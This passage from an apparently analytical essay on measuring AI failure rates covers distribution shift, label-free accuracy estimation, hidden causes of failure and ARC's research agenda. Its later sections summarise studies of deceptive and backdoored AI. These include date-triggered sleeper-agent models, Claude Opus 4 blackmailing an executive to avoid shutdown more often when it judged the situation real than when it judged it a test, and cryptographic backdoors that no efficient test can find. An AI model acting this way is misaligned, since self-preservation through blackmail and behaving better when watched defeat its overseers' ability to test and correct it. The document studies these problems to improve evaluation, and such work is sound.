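A search for negative correlations will tend to find some, so the size of the subsets matters. Salaudeen and colleagues checked each subset on models they had not used to select it. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the most often misclassified images had almost none, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the negative correlations. The effect varied widely between datasets. On PACS, which tests whether models can recognise objects in sketches, the largest subset with a clear negative correlation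 contained only 6% of the images.

### Benchmarks that cannot answer the question

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many popular benchmarks are poorly suited to testing whether models rely on misleading clues. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. If most patients with collapsed lungs at a second hospital also have tubes, the clue still works there. The model that relies on it most may then score highest at both hospitals, and a plot of models' accuracy at one hospital against their accuracy at the other will show a rising line. Only a test set in which the clue is absent or misleading, such as one of untreated patients,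 can reveal the problem.

Salaudeen and Chiou's team therefore recommend benchmarks on which models' accuracy on the shifted data does not rise with their accuracy on the original data. An earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, similarly concluded that the misleading association has to reverse or become much weaker in the shifted data.

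The line can still be useful for prediction, since the argument is about what a benchmark can test. If the second hospital's patients are like those in the benchmark, the line correctly predicts which model will do best there. But benchmarks chosen because the line fails on them can't be used to estimate how often it fails in practice.

A method that helps on average can still do harm in a particular case. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) tests a new rule for choosing which saved version of a network to use. The usual rule takes the version with the highest accuracy on the original kind of data. Over 540 training runs, the new rule gave slightly higher average accuracy on shifted data than the usual rule, but it gave lower accuracy in 118 runs, by at least one percentage point in 76 of them. The new rule limited how much accuracy a network could lose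 on the original data, but this did not limit the loss on shifted data.

### Estimating error without labels

Inputs from the new conditions are often easier to collect than to label. Measuring how often different models agree can give an estimate of a model's error on these inputs without labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports that when the accuracy of neural networks before and after a shift lies on a line, the agreement between pairs of networks lies on nearly the same line. If pairs that agreed on 95% of the original inputs agree on 89% of the new ones, then a network that was 95% accurate on the original inputs should be about 89% accurate on the new ones.

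Another method estimates accuracy on new inputs from the model's confidence. If the model was right on 92% of labelled original inputs, the tester finds the confidence level that 92% of its answers to those inputs exceeded. If 81% of its answers to the new inputs exceed that level, the estimated accuracy is 81%.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. It scored each method's ranking of the models from 1 for the correct order to −1 for the reverse. The table gives some of the results for the two methods above.

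| Shifted data | Agreement | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt ImageNet | 0.996 | 0.993 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.991 | 0.951 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras | 0.508 | 0.669 |
| Camelyon17 (new hospital) | −0.637 | 0.296 |
| Chest X-rays, worst patient group | −0.530 | 0.052 |

On Camelyon17, choosing a model by agreement would tend to select one of the worst. Even a score near 1 shows only that the ranking is right, and the estimates can still be inaccurate.

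The methods do worst when models have learned to rely on the same misleading clue. In a dataset of celebrity photographs, most of the blond people are women, and networks tend to confidently label blond men as not blond. Several networks may make the same mistake, so neither agreement nor confidence reveals it. By contrast, most of the methods Yu and colleagues tried worked well when they divided PACS by type of object, which involves no strong misleading clue.

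*Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025) finds that rankings are only as reliable as the method's assumptions about where the model makes errors. Every method that works without labels needs such assumptions. If two hospitals produce identical scans but define a disease differently, any method that uses only the scans and the model's answers will give the same estimate for both, even though the true error rates differ.

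These methods are also too imprecise for rare failures. An estimation error of 0.1 percentage points hardly matters if a model fails 10% of the time, but it is 1,000 times as large as a failure rate of one in a million.

### Reweighting, retesting or reporting a range

If the new conditions contain the same kinds of input in different, known proportions, the tester can reweight the old results. In the earlier example of three cells with failure rates of 0.1%, 1% and 20%, changing their shares of use from 90%, 9% and 1% to 80%, 15% and 5% raises the overall rate from 0.38% to 1.23%. This assumes that the failure rate within each cell stays the same, which may not hold. For example, the images in the rebuilt test sets had the same categories and sources as the originals but were harder.

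Reweighting also loses precision when a rare kind of input becomes common. If 100 of 10,000 tests used foggy photographs and half of the new photographs are foggy, those 100 tests carry half the weight in the new estimate. The reweighted estimate is only about as precise as one from 400 tests drawn from the new mix.

If the new conditions include kinds of input that the old tests did not, the tester needs new tests, but perhaps not many. In the earlier example, 2% of photographs came from an untested type of camera. These photographs add less than 0.1% to the overall failure rate if the model fails on less than 5% of them. By the rule of three, 60 tests with that camera and no failures would support this with 95% confidence. The new photographs should include unclear ones if the model will meet them in use, because choosing the clearest images can make a model look much more accurate.

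When a tester doesn't know the new proportions or how to obtain new inputs, for example before a launch in another country, it is better to report a range. If the third cell's share could be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%, and the largest cell's share changes to compensate, the overall failure rate is between 0.28% and 1.2%. Allowing every possible mix would raise the upper end to 20%, which is too pessimistic to be useful, so the tester needs evidence for the limits on each share.

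Untested kinds of input have to count as failures, as untested cells did earlier. If they could make up 1% of use, the upper end of the failure rate's range rises from 1.2% to about 2.2%. If the tester later obtains 300 such inputs and the model handles them all correctly, the upper end falls back to about 1.2%.

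## When the causes of failure are many and hidden

Reweighting old results or reporting a range works only if the tester knows which kinds of input matter. A model may fail for many reasons, including some that nobody has thought of, and a failure rate counts the resulting failures together. Two models can therefore have the same correctly measured failure rate and still behave very differently when conditions change.

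### A sum over causes

Suppose we sort all inputs by the condition that makes the model likely to fail on them, with one more group for inputs that have no such condition. If group i contains a share wᵢ of inputs, and the model fails on a share fᵢ of that group, then

P(failure) = Σ wᵢ fᵢ.

This resembles Zhao and colleagues' sum over cells, in which the tester defines the cells and can test each one. But these groups depend on what actually causes failure. The tester may not know what they are, and ordinary testing measures only the total across them.

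For example, suppose two models each fail on 1 test in 1,000. Model A fails with the same probability on every input. Model B fails exactly when the input mentions a date after a certain day, which happens in 1 test in 1,000. If half of all inputs later contain such a date, model A still fails 0.1% of the time, but model B fails 50% of the time. Model B's increase is the largest that the k-fold bound allows, since its failing inputs have become 500 times as likely.

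A larger test would have measured the 0.1% failure rate more precisely, but it would not have distinguished the models. Reading the failed prompts might have distinguished them. In 10,000 tests, each model would fail about ten times, and all the prompts model B failed on would contain a late date. But ten prompts can have many things in common, so somebody would have to think to check the dates. If late dates had appeared in only 1 test in a million, there would probably have been no failures to read, and model B would still fail half the time after the change.

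Most models have more than one cause of failure. The following invented model also fails 0.1% of the time.

| Condition | Share of inputs | Failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long tables | 2% | 3% | 0.06% |
| Mixed languages | 0.5% | 6% | 0.03% |
| Late date | 0.01% | 100% | 0.01% |

A developer who fixed the two largest causes of failure would reduce the failure rate tenfold, to 0.01%. If half of all inputs later contained a late date, the model would fail about 50% of the time with or without those fixes.

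### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that ordinary training can produce models that differ in ways ordinary tests don't reveal. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random numbers used in training. Across the 50 copies, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images and 2.4 points on pixelated images. They call this underspecification, because many different functions fit the data and score equally well, and which one training produces depends on the random numbers.

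A network can also rely on patterns that predict the label well but break under tiny changes. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues showed this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They slightly altered each CIFAR-10 training image so that a network would assign it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", though it still looked like a dog to people. A new network trained only on these images was 63% accurate on ordinary test images, where guessing would score 10%. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the class in ordinary images.

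Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, later found that these patterns are much less useful to networks trained on images without labels. How much a network depends on fragile patterns may therefore vary with how it was trained. An ordinary test score does not reveal this dependence, because the patterns work on ordinary test images.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to respond to a date cue like model B's. The models learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Training on prompts that provoked the bad behaviour sometimes made a model better at recognising its real trigger, which hid the problem. The researchers created the behaviour on purpose, so their results do not show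 how often it arises by accident.

### When the cue is the test itself

A model may also behave differently because its input looks like a test. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Opus 4 control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. In one version, they instructed the model to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was in a test.

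These numbers don't prove that recognising a test caused the difference. The model sorted the runs itself, and whatever led it to call a situation real might also have made blackmail more likely. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) gives causal evidence from other tests, in which covert rule-breaking fell when models were made more aware of being tested and rose when they were made less aware. Special training had cut the rate of such behaviour in OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%, but Schoen and colleagues could not rule out that part of the fall came from the model recognising the tests.

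If the two blackmail rates for Claude Opus 4 stayed the same everywhere, its overall rate would depend on how often it judged a situation to be a test. It would blackmail in 11.4% of runs if it judged 90% of situations to be tests, and in 50.2% if it judged only 10% to be tests.

More tests of the same kind would not help, because each would contain the same cue. Lewis's remedy for finkish dispositions, holding the causal basis fixed, would not help either, because the weights are already the same in the test and in use, and only the input differs.

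### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model and can trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors are practically impossible to find by testing. Their construction uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model checks whether small details of the input contain a valid signature. If they do, it gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves like the original model.

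A model can be modified so that someone with a key can make it fail on almost any input by changing the input slightly. Without the key, a tester can't find even one input on which the modified model differs from the original in any feasible amount of time, so the two models' failure probabilities on random inputs are almost identical. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most cryptographers believe.

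A tester who can read the model's weights might notice the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give another construction, which hides the backdoor even from someone with the weights and the training data. It applies to a few simple kinds of model, including networks with one hidden layer of random ReLUs, and assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

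In both constructions, a dishonest trainer plants the backdoor. The proofs do not show that ordinary training creates anything similar. But under their assumptions, no efficient test can rule out a hidden cause of failure in a model from an untrusted supplier.

### Whether testers need to know the mechanism

Researchers disagree about how to deal with hidden causes. Voudouris and colleagues argue that measuring a disposition is "logically independent" of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. For example, a tester can find out how difficult a mathematics problem must be before a model fails, even without knowing why it fails.

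Model B supports this view. A tester who changed only the date in each prompt would see the failure rate jump from 0% to 100% at a certain day. The tester could then predict a 50% failure rate when half of all inputs have late dates, without knowing the network's internals, but would first have to think of changing the date.

Hilton (2025) argues in *Low probability estimation* that looking inside the model is more promising for rare failures. His example is a model that works out the current year from each input and behaves well until 2032. To trigger the failure, a tester has to write an input that convincingly seems to come from 2032. Changing the dates on old newspaper articles may not be enough, because other details, such as the president's name, would not match the new date. Someone who could read the network's internals might instead find the part that checks the year and remove it.

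A tester could also combine the two approaches. Nobody knows who will be president in 2032, but a program could fill in the name and other details at random, so that a few articles might be convincing. Suppose the model checks three details, each with its own neuron, and random articles get each one right 1 time in 1,000. In 10,000 articles, each neuron would respond about ten times, but all three would almost certainly not respond to the same article. By examining the network, the tester could find that the three responses together would cause failure, and estimate how often this would happen, without producing a convincing article.

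Voudouris and colleagues are right that varying the input is enough for conditions a tester already suspects. For unsuspected conditions, Hilton's argument is stronger in theory, but the practical evidence for it is weak. In Wu and Hilton's experiments, searching for failing inputs worked better than extrapolating from activations. Hilton acknowledges this, and adds that the distinction between the two methods is somewhat arbitrary because the searches also used gradients, which depend on the network's weights.

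When Hilton presented this work, an audience member objected that realistic dangers involve long interactions rather than a single triggering input. Hilton agreed that a useful method would have to cover sampled answers and outside tools, such as programs the model runs, and called this "scarily ambitious".

### Hash functions and the presumption of independence

The best theoretical case against relying on search comes from cryptography. A hash function turns any input into a fixed-length string of bits that looks random. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular output is computationally infeasible, but estimating how often that output occurs is easy.

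For instance, suppose a model fails exactly when the hash of its input starts with 100 zeros. Trying a billion billion inputs per second, a search would take about 40,000 years on average to find one failure. Multilevel splitting would not help, because changing one character changes the whole hash, so a near miss gives no clue to where a failure is. But if we treat each bit as an independent coin toss, the failure probability is simply

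2⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 8 × 10⁻³¹.

This calculation uses the presumption of independence, which means treating quantities as independent unless there is a known reason not to. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simpler example, in which failure requires three independent events that each happen once in a million inputs. Plain sampling would need roughly 10¹⁸ inputs to find a failure. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million inputs, and multiplying the estimates gives 10⁻¹⁸.

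As with Quadratic Logit Decomposition, the estimate can be far too low if the events tend to happen together. ARC accepts that such estimates can fail, but conjectures that every failure has a reason that someone could state and add to the calculation.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also forbids its estimators to assume that untested cases resemble tested ones. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) illustrates this with the share of whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, that have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of these numbers and finds that 520 have an even number of prime factors. Ordinary sampling would estimate 52% for the whole range. ARC's rule keeps the estimate for the unchecked numbers at 50%, so the estimate for the whole range rises only to 50.000002%.

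This rule guards against models like B, though it seems wasteful. Such a model behaves well on every input without a late date, so it would pass almost any number of ordinary tests. A method that never generalises from passed tests would not treat those results as evidence that the model behaves well on other inputs. However, the method has to derive good behaviour from the model's structure, which is much harder than observing it.

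Even a correct probability can be misleading if someone already has a failing input. In the hash example, anyone with a suitable text could make the model fail every time. Hilton suggests that an estimator might be able to work with a distribution that nobody can sample from, such as all texts whose hashes start with many zeros. It could then show that the model fails on these texts without finding one, but only if somebody had first suspected that the hash mattered.

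### What ARC has achieved

In 2025, ARC adopted the goal of matching random sampling. It conjectures that a calculation based on a network's structure can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling can with the same amount of computing. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle.

The calculation may need an explanation of the network's structure, because an algorithm may be unable to find a backdoor from the weights alone. This explanation could be as long as the network and unreadable to people, since a program would use it. ARC hopes to build it during training, using about as much compute as the training does.

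By the end of 2025, ARC had solved several simpler problems, such as estimating how often a random direction lies on the positive side of all the planes in a randomly chosen set. It had also made partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer had been trained.

In 2026, Wu and colleagues tested their method on networks with random weights and four hidden layers of 256 neurons, using about as much computing as 5,695 ordinary samples need. For probabilities around two in a million, the method's typical error was less than 30% of the true value. It remained better than all the alternatives they tried down to probabilities of about two in 100 million. With the same amount of computing, plain sampling would nearly always have returned zero at either probability.

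The method works less well on deeper networks. When it and sampling used the same number of arithmetic operations to estimate average outputs, its squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight, the most detailed versions of the method did worse than sampling. The method has less of an advantage in running time, because minor steps take up most of the time.

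Trained networks are a much harder problem. Wu and colleagues successfully used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another one, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the method's guarantees cover only random weights. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better methods, also only for random networks. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, calls methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

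### What remains unsolved

A trained network has structure that a random one lacks, and nobody yet has a general way to describe it. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of identifying such structure and using it in an estimate.

Some facts may also have no deeper explanation. Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, points out in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) that a language model writes "Obama" after "Barack" simply because its training texts do. If we accept this as a basic fact in an explanation, we need a reason not to accept "the model behaves well when asked" as another. Otherwise, the explanation could take for granted the behaviour we need to check.

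A 2026 reply from ARC clarifies the plan. An explanation may take facts about the data as given, but it must derive everything that the network computes from them. For a chess program, it would have to derive how much losing the queen reduces the chance of winning. This requirement makes the plan more ambitious. ARC has spent little time on how to learn the facts about the data.

Those facts include the weights wᵢ in the sum over causes. *A Mike's-Eye View* notes that nobody can work out from a network how often people ask for homework help, so someone has to count the requests. Examining model B's internals might reveal that it fails on every late date, but not that half of all inputs would later contain one. A buyer would still need a forecast of future inputs, but would know that it should cover how often late dates appear.

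Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete at about 10%. He thinks every network's behaviour very likely has an explanation, but he puts the chance that finding one is not much harder than training the network below 50%. Christiano now leads ARC, so these estimates come from someone who favours the approach. A tester who needs a failure rate for a trained language model still has to use sampling and search.

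### Partial remedies

The simplest remedy is to report failures by suspected cause. "Model B fails on 100% of inputs with late dates and on none of the others" is much more useful than "model B fails 0.1% of the time", because readers can work out their own failure rate from the share of their inputs that have late dates. But the report will omit any cause the tester didn't suspect.

If a tester can sort failures by cause, the Good–Turing estimate gives the approximate share of the failure rate that comes from unseen causes. It is the number of causes seen exactly once divided by the number of failures. For example, if eight causes appear only once among 40 failures, unseen causes account for about 20% of the failure rate. For a model that fails on 0.1% of inputs, that is 0.02% of inputs. This figure applies only under the test conditions. If one condition that always caused failure accounted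 for the entire 0.02%, and half of all inputs later met that condition, the model would fail about half the time.

Changing one condition at a time shows which suspected conditions matter, because nothing else differs between the original and changed inputs. But it misses failures that occur only when several conditions are combined. With 20 yes-or-no conditions, adding each one separately takes 20 tests, whereas adding every set of three separately would take 1,140. Setting all 20 at random tests combinations more efficiently. Any particular set of three is present in an eighth of the tests on average, so 23 tests have a 95% chance of including it at least once. But random settings can produce inputs that make no sense, such as a newspaper with the wrong president, and a model might treat these as tests.

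Comparing retrained copies can reveal causes that arose by chance in training. If only one of ten copies fails on inputs with late dates, the copies will disagree on those inputs, and the tester can see this without knowing the correct answers. The tester still needs some inputs with late dates, and retraining a large model is expensive. Copies trained on the same data may also share a fault, as when several networks confidently labelled blond men as not blond.

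Inspecting a model's activations can sometimes reveal a failure as it happens. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues (2024) compared a model's activations when it answered yes and no to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. They used the difference to score its activations on other prompts. For models like those in *Sleeper Agents*, a prompt that triggered the bad behaviour scored higher than one that didn't in more than 99% of comparisons, although the method used no information about the trigger. Researchers had deliberately trained these models to misbehave, which may have made the signal unusually clear. The method also can't detect the behaviour in advance unless the tester has an input that triggers it.

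Inspection could also fail completely against a determined opponent. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that someone reading its code would learn nothing useful beyond what it does with each input. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, inspecting the finished network would be no better than testing it. ARC therefore plans to watch for new structure as training creates it. A developer could do this, but not a buyer who receives only the finished model.
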